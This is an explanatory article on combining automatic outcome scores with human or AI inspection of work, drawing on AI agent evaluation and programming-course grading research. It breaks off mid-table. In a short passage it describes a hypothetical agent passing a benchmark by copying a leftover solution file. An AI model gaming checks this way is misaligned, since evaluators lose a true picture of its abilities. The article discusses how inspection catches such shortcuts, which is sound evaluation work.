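# Combining outcome scores with inspection of work in AI capability evaluation

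## What do an outcome score and an inspection of work each measure?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as repair a faulty program or answer a graduate-level chemistry question. Its result is usually an outcome score, a number that evaluators compute from the final answer or product alone, such as the share of tasks on which the system's code passes a set of automatic tests. Inspection of work is any examination of how the system reached its result or how well it made its product. Teachers know both kinds of evidence, because a student's program can pass its tests, or an answer can match the key, for reasons that have little to do with what the student understands.

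### How an automatic check produces a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, one small programming task might ask for a function called `median` that accepts a list of numbers and returns their median. (The median is the middle number once the list is in order or, when the list has an even length, the average of the two middle numbers.) Three unit tests check each submission automatically. Each test is a short program that calls the function with a known input and compares the result with a known answer. The correct results are 2 for `[3, 1, 2]`, 7 for `[7]`, and 2.5 for `[4, 1, 3, 2]`. A submission passes if all three results match.

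An AI system would normally attempt this as an agent. Software around the model supplies tools, such as a file editor and a command line, and calls the model repeatedly until it submits something or reaches a limit. One attempt at one task is called a run here and a "trial" in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. When the run ends, the check executes the three tests on the file the agent left and records a pass or a fail. Larger coding benchmarks work the same way. In SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic gives as an example, the agent receives a bug report from a popular Python project, and its solution succeeds only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed.

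Models behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat each task. A system that passes a task in three runs out of four has a 75% success rate on it, and the benchmark's pass rate is the average of these rates over all tasks. Anthropic describes two other ways to combine the results. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. With a 75% success rate and three independent runs, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. All of these are outcome scores because they are calculated only from final results.

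Programming courses can grade students' code automatically. On the grading platform Gradescope, the instructor uploads a setup script and a grading script, and the platform runs the grading script on each submission and sends back the result (*Grading a Programming Assignment*, Gradescope help page). Students can resubmit as often as they like, and the last submission counts. *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (2023), a systematic review, reports that unit testing is the main technique in such tools and that few of them assess whether code is readable, documented or easy to maintain.

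An outcome score measures only whether the final product met the conditions written into the check. Automatic grading by code is fast, cheap and reproducible, and it lets people solve a problem in their own way. One student may find the median by sorting, another by crossing off the largest and smallest numbers in turn, and a teacher has no reason to mark either of them down. For this reason, Anthropic's guide for evaluators advises grading what an agent produced rather than the route it took. The guide also advises against trusting a score until somebody has read some of the records behind it. Evaluators can leave the route out of the score and still use it to check whether the score measures what it appears to measure.

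### Three ways to inspect the work

Product review means reading the finished work, such as code or a proof, against standards that the automatic check does not cover. A reviewer of the median function might notice that it crashes on an empty list, or that it sorts the caller's own list instead of a copy and so scrambles data that another part of the program still needs. The three unit tests cover neither fault. Reviewers often use a rubric, a set of written criteria and levels for judging work. A rubric for this function might give full marks for a sensible response to an empty list and half marks for a crash with a clear error message. Gradescope lets an instructor add such a rubric, and comments on particular lines, to an assignment that the platform also grades automatically.

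Transcript review means reading the record of a run, which contains the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its actions, the outputs of its tools and the submission. Evaluators also call this record a log or a trajectory. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into inputs (everything the agent receives before it acts), execution (the loop of reasoning, tool calls and responses) and outputs (the submission and its grading).

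Suppose that an agent working on the median task lists the files in its working directory, finds one called `solution.py` that the task's author forgot to delete, and copies the function out of it. The submitted code is correct, so a reviewer who sees only the product would find nothing wrong. The copying appears only in the transcript. To judge it, a reviewer needs to see the agent's inputs as well as its actions, because the instructions may have allowed the agent to use any file it found. The transcript can also change how a reviewer interprets a failure. An agent that types the command to start Python, receives "command not found" and gives up after five attempts has failed the task, but probably not because it doesn't know what a median is.

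Transcripts can run to thousands of steps, which is more than most people will read, so evaluators also use scanners. A scanner is an AI model instructed to search transcripts for a defined kind of event and grade what it finds. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) also count simple keyword searches as scanners. They call the original task score "primary" and whatever evaluators later extract from the logs "secondary".

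Questioning is asking the maker of a piece of work to explain it or to predict how it behaves. For example, a teacher might ask a student what their function will return for 1, 2, 9, or what goes wrong if the line that sorts is deleted. A student who understands the function can answer in a few seconds, while one who copied it from a friend may be stuck. Neither the code nor a record of the typing would be enough to establish whether the student understands it. But questioning also tests the ability to explain, and some people write correct programs and explain them badly, so a poor answer is weaker evidence of poor understanding than it seems.

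### Validity and reliability

The vocabulary for these problems comes from psychological and educational testing. Three professional bodies in the United States, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), have published joint testing standards since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score, so the same test can have high validity for one purpose and low validity for another. Three passes on the median task are decent evidence that the function works on those three lists. They are weaker evidence that its author knows what a median is, and very weak evidence that the author could write statistical software for a hospital. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) argues that it matters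 most for benchmarks of abstract abilities such as "reasoning".

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automating grading can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score instead of the ability they wanted to know about. The network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to define that ability precisely before they start, because the definition limits what they may claim afterwards.

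Reliability is a separate matter. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines it as the extent to which scores are consistent across occasions, across editions of a test and across the people who score the answers. In the contrast that the National Academies draw, reliability is about whether a test measures something consistently, and validity is about what that something is. Two lines of Python are enough to separate them:

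```python
def median(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

This function computes the mean instead of the median. It passes all three tests because the mean and median are equal for each input (2 for 3, 1, 2; 7 for 7 alone; and 2.5 for 4, 1, 3, 2). Given 1, 2, 9, it returns 4, where the median is 2. The score is perfectly repeatable, but it doesn't prove that the author can compute a median.

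Running the tests again would not help, because averaging over repeated runs reduces random error but not systematic error, or bias. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe the classical account, in which a test taker's "true score" is the average score they would obtain over many repetitions of the procedure, and measurement error is the difference between that average and the score on any one occasion. By this definition, the two-line function has a true score of three out of three and a measurement error of zero, but a true score need not reflect the skill in question. Lee and Harris note that bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability.

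Whether repetition reveals the flaw depends on what counts as a repetition, though, and Lee and Harris stress that no single definition is correct. If each repetition used new lists of numbers instead of the same three, the two-line function would pass on some sets and fail on most, and this inconsistency would reveal its flaw. An evaluator who repeats the runs without varying the tests cannot see it.

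Inspection has its own reliability problem. Two teachers who read the same median function may disagree about how many marks to deduct for the crash on an empty list. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different reviewers give the same work the same judgement. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the joint American standards, treats variation between qualified raters as a source of error in the score. (AERA is the American Educational Research Association, another of the three publishers.) Inspection can thus correct a misleading score but also introduce disagreements that the automatic check did not have.

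### False passes and false fails

Call work sound if it shows the ability that the task is meant to measure. Setting the result of the check against the soundness of the work gives four cases, here with the median task in each:

| | Sound work | Unsound work |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | The function sorts the list and takes the middle. | **False pass:** the function computes the mean. |
| **Fail** | **False fail:** the function is correct, but the check opens only a file called `stats.py`, a name missing from the instructions. | The function returns the first number in the list. |

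A false pass is a run or submission that the check scores as a success although it does not show the ability under test. A false fail is one that the check scores as a failure because of a faulty task, tool or check. The run in which the agent could not start Python is a false fail, even though the agent produced no sound work, because the failure gives little information about the agent's ability.

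Some false passes come from contamination, which means that the system was exposed to test questions or answers before the test, usually through its training data. Others come from a shortcut, which is a way to pass the check without using the ability the task is meant to measure. The agent took a shortcut when it copied `solution.py`. The two-line function involves neither contamination nor a shortcut, and its author may have made an honest mistake that went undetected because the three lists were badly chosen.

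Which cell a piece of work falls into depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. A median function that handles every ordinary list but crashes on an empty one is sound if the question is whether its author can compute a median, but not if the question is whether a company could use the code in its payroll system. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish internal validity, which concerns the step from score to capability, from external validity, which concerns the step from capability to real-world usefulness. An evaluator who doubts only the second step can accept every pass as genuine and still have reason to read the code.

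False passes raise the total and false fails lower it, so the two can offset each other. Suppose a check passes 60 of 100 runs, but 6 of those passes are false and 10 of the 40 failures are sound work. The corrected total is 60 − 6 + 10, or 64, which is only four points higher, although the check misjudged 16 runs. If all 16 errors had been false passes, the corrected total would have been 44. Even then, a ranking of two systems might still hold if both had gained equally from the same weak tests, so a large number of errors does not by itself mean that the conclusion was wrong.

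### When is inspection worth its price?

Better tests can reduce the need for inspection. Adding the list 1, 2, 9 to the median task catches the two-line function with almost no extra effort, and no reviewer needs to look for it again. Kirgis and colleagues accept the point in theory but doubt that it holds in practice, because as tasks grow longer and success becomes harder to define, evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut that an agent will find. Often, too, somebody will have read a submission to discover that the fourth list was missing.

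An evaluation is meant to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, and the next directory will probably contain no `solution.py`. The argument that only results count, and that an agent resourceful enough to find the file deserves its pass, is therefore much weaker in an evaluation than in real work, where it has some merit if nobody minds where the code came from.

The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. Expert reviewers are expensive and slow. Scanners are cheaper, but Kirgis and colleagues concede that repeated readings of million-token transcripts (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) can still cost too much, and that an AI judge may reintroduce the problems it was meant to solve. An evaluator with a fixed budget could spend the money on more tasks or more runs instead. Kirgis and colleagues answer that reading a few transcripts closely yields more information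 than additional runs would. That must be true of the two-line function, which would pass a thousand reruns, but it may not be true of a benchmark with strong tests and few false results, where a week of reading might not change any result.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using automatic evaluation as a baseline or screening tool, alongside periodic human review. The Network does not specify how much review to do, which runs to review or who should review them. Those choices depend on how common false passes and false fails are, how well reviewers recognise them, and how the score will be used. Inspection is worthwhile when it changes the conclusion by enough to justify its cost and its own errors.

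## What did classroom studies find behind correct answers?

Mathematics education has a real counterpart to the invented `median` function that passes its tests by computing a mean. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old, called Benny in the paper, who progressed through his tests faster than most of his class while using rules for decimals and fractions that were often wrong.

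### Benny's decimal rule

Benny had learned mathematics since second grade through Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI). Pupils worked alone through a long sequence of small objectives and had to score at least 80 percent on a test of each one before moving on. An aide marked the work against a key and returned it directly to the pupil, so the teacher heard of a misunderstanding only if the pupil raised it. Benny was in a small group that had completed more units than the rest of the class, and his teacher thought he was one of her best mathematics pupils. Erlwanger had come to help children who needed remedial work, and Benny did not seem to need it.

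In conversation, though, Benny said that 2/10 was 1.2. He converted a fraction by adding the top and the bottom and then finding a place for the decimal point, so 4/11 and 11/4 both came out as 1.5, which didn't trouble him. When he calculated with decimals, he ignored the points, worked with the digits as whole numbers, and gave the answer as many decimal places as he could count in the whole problem. These are some of the results that Erlwanger recorded:

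| Problem | Whole-number result | Decimal places counted | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .7 × .5 | 35 | 2 | .35 | .35 |
| 8 × .4 | 32 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| .3 + .4 | 7 | 2 | .07 | .7 |
| .44 + .44 | 88 | 4 | .0088 | .88 |
| 2 + .8 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

For multiplication, this method is standard and always works. A number with m decimal places is a/10ᵐ for some whole number a, and one with n places is b/10ⁿ. Their product is ab/10ᵐ⁺ⁿ (35/100 for .7 × .5), and their sum is (a·10ⁿ + b·10ᵐ)/10ᵐ⁺ⁿ. Benny in effect computed the sum as (a + b)/10ᵐ⁺ⁿ, without first converting both numbers to the same unit. For positive numbers, that gives the right answer only when neither has decimal places.

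A test on multiplying decimals cannot reveal the fault in Benny's rule, however long the test is, because the rule and the correct method give the same answer on every item. IPI tested one objective at a time. A test on adding decimals would have exposed the rule, but when Benny fell short of the 80 percent needed to pass, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. The worksheets made this easier because some began with a solved example, and Erlwanger watched him trace over the model and then work rapidly through the rest. Benny might have passed even a mixed test, since getting eight multiplications right and two additions wrong would have given him exactly 80 percent.

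The key also failed some correct answers because it listed only one form of each. A pupil who wrote 2/4 where the key had 1/2 lost the mark. Benny knew the two were equal, and he concluded that his other rejected answers were also correct but in the wrong form. He called the search for the form listed in the key "a wild goose chase". Because the key sometimes rejected correct answers, he had a reason to ignore it when it was right.

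Over eight weeks of twice-weekly visits, Erlwanger explored these rules and then tried to correct them. Five weeks later Benny could write 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as .08, but he again gave .07 for .3 + .4. He accepted .7 for 3/10 + 4/10 and saw no conflict, because the fractions had no decimals. Measuring things unsettled him more. He was 157.5 cm tall and his friend was 145.5 cm, and he knew their heights added up to 303.0 cm, although his rule gave 30.30.

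Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, traced how 253 later publications used the Benny study. About a quarter of the citations (79 of 311) were for the claim that correct answers do not imply understanding. The most common use (36%) was to support the broader point that pupils form their own conceptions of mathematics. Leatham and Winiecke think the study deserves its influence, although they acknowledge that some authors who cite it get details wrong or generalise too far.

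Benny's case alone is enough to refute the assumption behind IPI's tests that a pupil who passes each one has mastered its content. The same thing could happen wherever tests cover one skill at a time and answers are marked against a key. But a single case cannot show how many of Benny's classmates were in the same position, or that IPI was to blame, as Erlwanger believed. Establishing blame would require comparing IPI pupils with similar children taught in another way.

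### Questions about programs that had just passed

Nearly fifty years later, researchers in Finland measured the problem in programming. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) studied an online introductory course taught in English to working adults. At three points, students submitted a program for automatic testing and then answered two or three written questions about it.

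One exercise asked for a function that takes a note name and a pitch, such as G and 4, and returns them joined as G4. Eighty-two students answered questions about the names of the function's two parameters, the source of their values when a supplied test page runs the function, and the difference between returning a value and printing it. Of these students, 5% got the names wrong, 33% the source of the values, and 28% the difference between returning and printing. Of the 72 whose programs had passed every test, 27 got at least one question wrong. On an exercise that used nested loops to print rocket countdowns, slightly under a third of 68 students failed at least one question. A repeated mistake was to say that the inner loop printed "Lift off!", although that line was outside it. On the hardest exercise, about half of the 33 students who answered failed a question.

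Lehtinen and colleagues then compared students whose programs had passed. After the function exercise, those who answered every question correctly earned a median of 98% of the points in the next four chapters, against 50% for those who did not. They also attempted 75% of the exercises near the end of the course, against 33%. After the loops exercise, the gaps were much smaller (86% against 71% of points, and 74% against 64% of exercises) and could easily be due to chance. Students who had taken programming courses before also tended to answer better (correlation 0.43), so that experience may explain part of the gap after the function exercise.

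The course gave the same points for any answer, right or wrong, so students had little to gain from cheating or from answering carefully.

Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, replaced the handwritten questions with multiple-choice ones that software generated from each student's program. The 291 engineering students had already passed a first programming course. They had to write a program that averaged a list of rainfall figures while ignoring invalid entries, and they could resubmit up to nine times. All but 13 ended with a program that passed every test, yet 79 of the 291 (27%) got at least one question about their own code wrong.

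| Question about the student's own program | Wrong answers | Median course points if right | Median course points if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these are variable names? | 42 of 291 | 5,272 | 5,603.5 |
| From which line can execution jump to this error-handling block? | 36 of 243 | 5,366 | 4,227.5 |
| What is the purpose of this line? | 10 of 291 | 5,348 | 3,941 |

Students who misidentified variable names did no worse in the course than the others, so that mistake was apparently not informative. Students who answered wrongly about what the program does or why a line is there did worse. Those gaps are statistically significant, though the largest rests on only ten students.

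### Oral checks when AI can write the code

These students submitted their programs in 2020 and 2021, before AI assistants that could do such exercises were widely available. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) reports that students very rarely asked such an assistant for an explanation, and concludes that assignments judged by what students submit are now much less useful for finding out whether they understand their code. Several courses have since gone back to asking students about their code in person.

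*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory course at Utah State University that lifted its ban on AI tools in autumn 2025. In return, each of the 96 students had to explain every weekly assignment to a trained teaching assistant in a 15-minute interview, which counted for most of the assignment's mark. Students pasted rather than typed 68.1% of characters, up from 61.0% the year before, with any insertion of more than two characters counted as a paste. Time on task and keystrokes did not change detectably. On two supervised exams identical to those of the previous two years, average scores changed by −0.15% to +2.4%, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

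Fowles and colleagues take this as a sign that the interviews limited the harm of AI use. They may be right, and 90% of the students who took the survey said the interviews motivated them to understand their code. But the course also moved its lectures to video that autumn and used class time for exercises, and no comparison group had AI without interviews. The exam results would look the same if the new format had made up for the harm, or if there had been little harm to prevent.

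The usual objection to oral checks is that they are hard to scale. Teachers raised this more consistently than any other objection at a workshop described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026). *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reports that studies of oral exams in computing repeatedly find that examiners' hours grow with enrolment and that consistency depends on a script.

Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code*, used an AI model to question students about their code. In an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University that allowed AI assistance, 247 students took 546 typed examinations of 16 minutes each. The AI examiner asked three questions about specific lines of the student's code and adjusted the difficulty based on the answers. A second AI agent graded the transcript, and another reviewed the code without seeing the examination.

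The course's automatic tests barely distinguished between students. On the second exercise, 99.4% of those who took the oral examination had scored 90 or more on the tests, but their oral scores, which reflected how well they could discuss their code, ranged from 15 to 93. On the third exercise, the oral score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the student's average grade across the degree. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two orderings are unrelated.) The oral score was almost unrelated to the AI reviewer's score for the quality of the same code, with a correlation of −0.07.

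These oral scores were much more consistent across regradings than across exams. When Sarne and colleagues had the AI regrade the same transcripts, the scores barely changed (an agreement of 0.978, where 1 is perfect). Scores from two exams of the same student on different exercises had a correlation of only 0.31. Part of that gap must reflect real differences in understanding, since a student may understand one program better than another, but the study cannot separate these differences from error. Human examiners may do no better. Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which staff gave all 628 students two five-minute oral exams, and those scores had a correlation of 0.34.

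No human examined the same students for comparison, so the system's error rate is unknown. Students appealed 23 grades and won 16 of the appeals, including all five about the oral part. The successful appeals give only a lower limit on the number of errors, because students whose marks were too high had no reason to appeal. The appeals also revealed a systematic fault in the AI's code review. On the third exercise, it had deducted points in 148 of 216 reviews for a flaw in a file that the course staff had supplied.

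### What an edit history can show

Other courses record how students produce their code. Tran, Brown and Price (2026), in *I never knew what Provena did*, surveyed students in a 158-student Python course that required Provena, an editor extension that logs keystrokes and marks which parts of a file the student typed and which they pasted. Nobody had yet measured how accurately it detects cheating, so the instructors did not use it to accuse anyone. Many students feared it would flag them for ordinary behavior, such as getting the code right the first time. Others assumed it only counted keystrokes and thought retyping an AI's answer would defeat it.

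The fear of false alarms has some basis. Tran and colleagues describe an earlier course that let students check their own logs for signs of plagiarism. The check flagged nearly every file, because the assignments began with starter code that students had pasted in as instructed.

Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, used public records of people writing and programming, some with AI suggestions, to test a classifier that uses only the size and timing of edits. They had no recordings of anyone pasting in a whole AI answer and then touching it up, so they simulated this. The classifier found nearly all the simulated cases and wrongly flagged 1 of 1,447 real writing sessions and 1 of 219 real programming records. It was much worse at distinguishing people who had accepted some AI suggestions from people who had used few or none. Davalos and Zhang acknowledge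 that the near-perfect result is partly due to how they defined the simulated behaviour, which included the large early insertions that the classifier detects. When the simulated writer pasted in smaller chunks, detection fell to 82.5%, and patiently retyping the answer would evade timing measures entirely.

A small error rate can still be a problem when the offence is rare. A simpler rule, which flags any single burst of more than 511 characters, caught 97% of the simulated writing cases and flagged 1.7% of the real sessions. Suppose that 10 students in a class of 300 paste in a complete essay. The rule would flag about 10 of them and about 5 of the other 290, so about one flag in three would fall on a student who hadn't done so. Drafting in another program or dictating can produce the same pattern. Davalos and Zhang would use a flag to start a conversation with the student, but never as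 proof.

Even a perfect history would show only how the code got into the file. One student in the Bar-Ilan course submitted code with strong signs of machine generation, then explained step by step how it worked and scored 92. Another could not explain a `break` statement in their own script, insisted the loop kept running, and said they had not written that line.

### Lack of ability, or lack of skill at explaining?

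Some of the wrong answers in these studies are probably failures of expression. Many of the adults on the Finnish course were not native English speakers, and Lehtinen and colleagues could not always tell a confused idea from a badly worded one. One student wrote that "event listeners are activated" as a page opens, which could mean that the program registers them (correct) or runs them (incorrect). Another gave the parameter names as "C and 3", which are values that one might pass to the function. That student may have understood the function but not known the word "parameter". At Bar-Ilan, a switch between Hebrew and English garbled one student's answer, and the student had to appeal.

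Difficulty expressing answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 27% of the engineering students still got at least one multiple-choice question wrong. Carelessness could account for some of these errors, but the researchers did not interview anyone to find out. It might also explain the lower course points, since careless students presumably lose marks elsewhere too. Lehtinen and colleagues had already conceded in 2021 that they did not know whether such questions measure comprehension, knowledge of terminology or only careful answering.

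The link between oral scores and degree grades leaves the same doubt, because a student who writes well tends to do better on both. At Bar-Ilan, longer answers earned higher scores. Controlling for length lowered the correlation with degree grades on the third exercise from 0.415 to 0.349, so most of it remained, but length is only a crude measure of fluency.

Benny is a useful check on the opposite mistake. He explained his rules readily and consistently, and a listener who marked him on fluency would have passed him. What gave him away was the answer to a new sum. The same distinction helps with the programming students. Someone who says that the inner loop prints "Lift off!" has made a false prediction about their own program, and no allowance for clumsy English turns it into a true one. A vague account of why the loop is there is much weaker evidence, and a muddled technical term is weaker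 still. (Whether an AI model's account of its own work is evidence in the same way is a separate question.)

A false prediction does not settle what a student can do. A student who reaches a working rainfall program by trial and error, with test feedback after each of ten attempts, has shown they can produce working code under those conditions, but they may not manage it without the feedback or when the task changes. Teachers at the 2026 workshop considered having students modify their own homework during the exam. This tests the ability more directly than asking for an explanation, because a student who struggles to explain the code can still change it.

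## How do courses combine automatic tests with human grading?

Many programming courses mark a student's code twice, once by running it and once by reading it. *Assignment Grading*, by Zelenski and Troccoli, describes how this works in CS107, a Stanford course that uses C. Software runs each submission against a set of tests and measures a few aspects of its quality, and then a teaching assistant reads the code.

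### What software marks and what people mark

The automatic tests check only the program's behaviour. Staff list what the specification requires the program to do, including how it should respond to invalid input, and write a test for each item. Each test is pass or fail, and the points for passed tests add up to a functionality score. Students can run a few basic tests before they submit, but staff keep the rest secret. A student who hard-codes the expected outputs of the basic tests gets zero for all of them.

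Software also measures qualities that can be put in numbers. At Stanford, a program loses points for compiler warnings and memory errors, and earns full efficiency points if it takes no more than two or three times as long as the staff solution. Other courses use static analysis, software that examines code without running it. It can find overly long lines, duplicated code, or functions without comments.

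People judge most of the design and readability. Stanford's teaching assistants read the code as a team manager would before accepting it into a shared project. They write comments and place the work in a band, from "great" down to "multiple major issues". In the `median` function, static analysis could find a line of 120 characters, but probably only a person would notice that `data2` is a poor name for the sorted list.

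Courses divide grading between software and people in different ways. In a Harvard course on the language R, teaching fellows mark style by hand and subtract half a point for each kind of fault, such as inconsistent indentation or overly long lines, according to Harvard's *Feedback* page. In *CS50 Grading*, a guide for school teachers who use Harvard's introductory course, software marks both correctness and style. The teacher marks only design, but can override the automatic marks.

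At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, students run visible tests as they work. Staff then rerun the code with extra hidden tests and read it for clarity and efficiency. Della Vedova (2026), in *Improving Coding Assignments with Partial Auto-Grading and Immediate Feedback*, reports that the share of students who had to resubmit fell from 15% to 5% in the first year of this system, while average marks barely changed. He had also redesigned the assignments, so the tests may not account for the whole drop in resubmissions. One teaching assistant stressed that staff still had to open the files by hand to make sure nobody was bypassing the checks.

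Partial credit is harder to assign with automatic tests. Suppose a program is correct except for one small error in the line that reads its input file. Its outputs will be wrong and it will fail nearly every test, though a person reading the code could see how close it came. Pieterse and Liebenberg (2017), in *Automatic vs manual assessment of programming tasks*, compared the two methods and concluded that automatic marking seemed less feasible for practical tests and exams than for lab sessions. Of 77 assignments, software gave 37 a score of 30 or less, while people gave 6 a score that low. The software also gave more top marks.

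Stanford accepts this harshness deliberately. Its graders give no functionality points for code that is nearly right, and Zelenski and Troccoli advise students to build a program one working feature at a time. This is reasonable if the mark is meant to measure how much of the program works, but less so if it is meant to measure how much the student understands, because a single slip can lose as many points as a dozen misconceptions. AI benchmarks that require every test to pass also give no credit for a near miss, which may be right for software that somebody has to use but discards information about ability.

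### Human graders and simple style rules

A person or a program could count the long lines in the Harvard examples. In *Human vs. Automated Coding Style Grading in Computing Education*, Perretta, Weimer and DeOrio (2019) studied a University of Michigan course in which 943 students, working alone or in pairs, made 621 submissions for a C++ project. Fifteen paid student graders had marked the code's style using written instructions and a rubric, with one grader per submission. For each criterion, they gave 2 points if the code always met it, 1 if it usually did, and 0 if it almost never did. Perretta and colleagues then ran static analysis on the same code and compared its warnings with the graders' marks.

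If the warnings and the marks had measured the same thing, submissions with more warnings would have received lower marks. The relationship was weak for line length (a correlation of −0.22) and for deeply nested code (−0.21). It was nearly absent for the use of helper functions, the short functions that save a programmer from repeating code (−0.07 with overlong functions and −0.12 with duplicated lines). About 27% of the submissions with full marks for line length had ten or more overlong lines, while about 23% of those with zero marks had no overlong lines. One student received full marks for helper functions despite 746 lines of duplicated code.

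Perretta and colleagues had planned to judge the tools against the graders' marks, but gave that up because the graders were inconsistent with one another and had missed many clear-cut cases. They concluded that static analysis is more accurate than the graders were on criteria that a simple rule can express.

The software's results for line length are hard to dispute, since a computer counts characters without error. The graders used a soft limit of 80 characters and the software used 90, but that difference cannot explain why graders gave zeros to code with no long lines. The results for helper functions are less convincing, because duplicated lines are only a symptom of poor structure. Raw counts also penalise long programs, and a student with ten overlong lines in a thousand may well deserve "usually". The graders were undergraduates with little training, so experienced reviewers might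 have done better.

The tools also could not replace the graders altogether. One static check warns about variable names shorter than three characters. It would flag `i` as a loop counter, which programmers commonly accept, but not a function whose eight inputs are called `arg1` to `arg8`. Perretta and colleagues recommend leaving the simple rules to software, so that a few well-trained people can spend their time on things like names. They also recommend that most graders choose between two levels instead of three, because the graders could not reliably tell code with some faults from code with many. The tutorials for EECS 280, a Michigan programming course, now show students how to run similar checks themselves, with the same limits of 90 characters a line and 100 tokens of duplicated code.

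### Feedback from software, people or both

Kristiansen, Nicolajsen and Brabrand's *Feedback on Student Programming Assignments*, from the 2023 Koli Calling conference on computing education, reports an experiment with first-semester students at the IT University of Copenhagen. The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups, and 117 students turned up. One group could ask teaching assistants for help, one could upload code to an automatic checker called Kattis, and one could do both. Kattis gave only a verdict, such as "incorrect" or "partially correct", and did not show which tests had failed.

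Everyone had about an hour to write a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 1,000, with words in place of the multiples of 3 and 5 and a count that restarts at 100. The results favoured the group with both kinds of help:

| | Assistants only (39 students) | Kattis only (42) | Both (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all 14 tests | about 30% | 45% | over 60% |
| Median time spent | 51 min 29 s | 46 min 30 s | 34 min 21 s |
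| Four or fewer style warnings | about 20% | about 30% | over 40% |

Only the differences between the first and last groups were statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that adding assistants to Kattis improved the code. The assistants had more effect on how students felt than on their code. Women who had only Kattis reported more unmet need for help than women who could ask a person. Women generally preferred human feedback, while men had no clear preference, but only 25 of the students were women.

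This experiment studied feedback and learning, not whether software or people grade more accurately. Its evidence on learning is indirect, because Kristiansen and colleagues measured one easy exercise on one day and did not test what students could do later without help. They also acknowledge that the comparison favoured the groups with Kattis, since the same tool gave the feedback and measured the result. Students with Kattis could keep uploading until the verdict changed. Of the 16 students in the assistants-only group who passed no tests, half had handed in code that did not compile, which Kattis would have reported at once. An AI agent that can query a benchmark's scoring tests while it works has the same advantage over one that cannot, so their pass rates are not comparable.

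### A machine score as a check on a human one

In programming courses, software and people mostly judge different things, but in large essay tests they both judge the quality of the writing. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, uses a program called e-rater to score essays. Its developers train it on thousands of essays that people have already scored, to identify patterns in features such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation that distinguish the better ones.

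Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, noted that automated essay scoring systems could not then judge an argument or the truth of a claim. An early version of e-rater gave its highest score to a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times, while human readers gave it the lowest possible score.

ETS therefore used e-rater alone only where little was at stake, as in a practice version of its TOEFL test of English. In the real TOEFL, e-rater's score and a person's both counted towards the result. For the GRE, ETS used e-rater's score only as what it called a check score, which Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe. A person and e-rater score the essay separately. If the two scores are close enough, the human score stands. If not, a second person reads the essay, and its score is the average of the two human scores.

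*E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) reports a test of this design on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. The study used the final score from one sitting, based on at least four human ratings, as the standard and measured how well different ways of scoring the other sitting predicted it.

| Scoring of each essay | Within half a point of the standard | Within one point |
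|---|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One person, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two people | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person and e-rater combined | 77.7% | 94.2% |

The check triggered a second reading about 15% of the time. At the half-point level, a second reader for every essay would have gained 3.7 percentage points, and the check gained 2.6. Combining the machine's score with the human one did slightly better still. But this test could not have revealed a bias that the machine and the readers shared, because the standard consisted of human ratings and e-rater was also trained on human ratings.

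A combined score also includes some of the machine's bias. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, describe notable differences between average machine and human scores for certain demographic groups. A check score is less exposed to this bias. Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, deliberately biased the scoring model and found that the need for extra readings rose by 5% to 8%, while the final scores came closer to those from all-human scoring. This is probably because a worse machine disagrees with people more often, which brings in more human readers.

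ETS researchers Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) nevertheless argue for replacing the check with a combined score, and present supporting evidence in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*.

### Four rules for combining the marks

Suppose that a course gives each submission one mark out of 100 for tests and another for quality. Submission A passes every test but is badly written, and gets 100 and 40. Submission B fails some tests but is clear and well designed, and gets 70 and 90. Whether A or B comes out ahead depends on the rule for combining the marks:

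| Rule | A (tests 100, quality 40) | B (tests 70, quality 90) |
|---|---|---|
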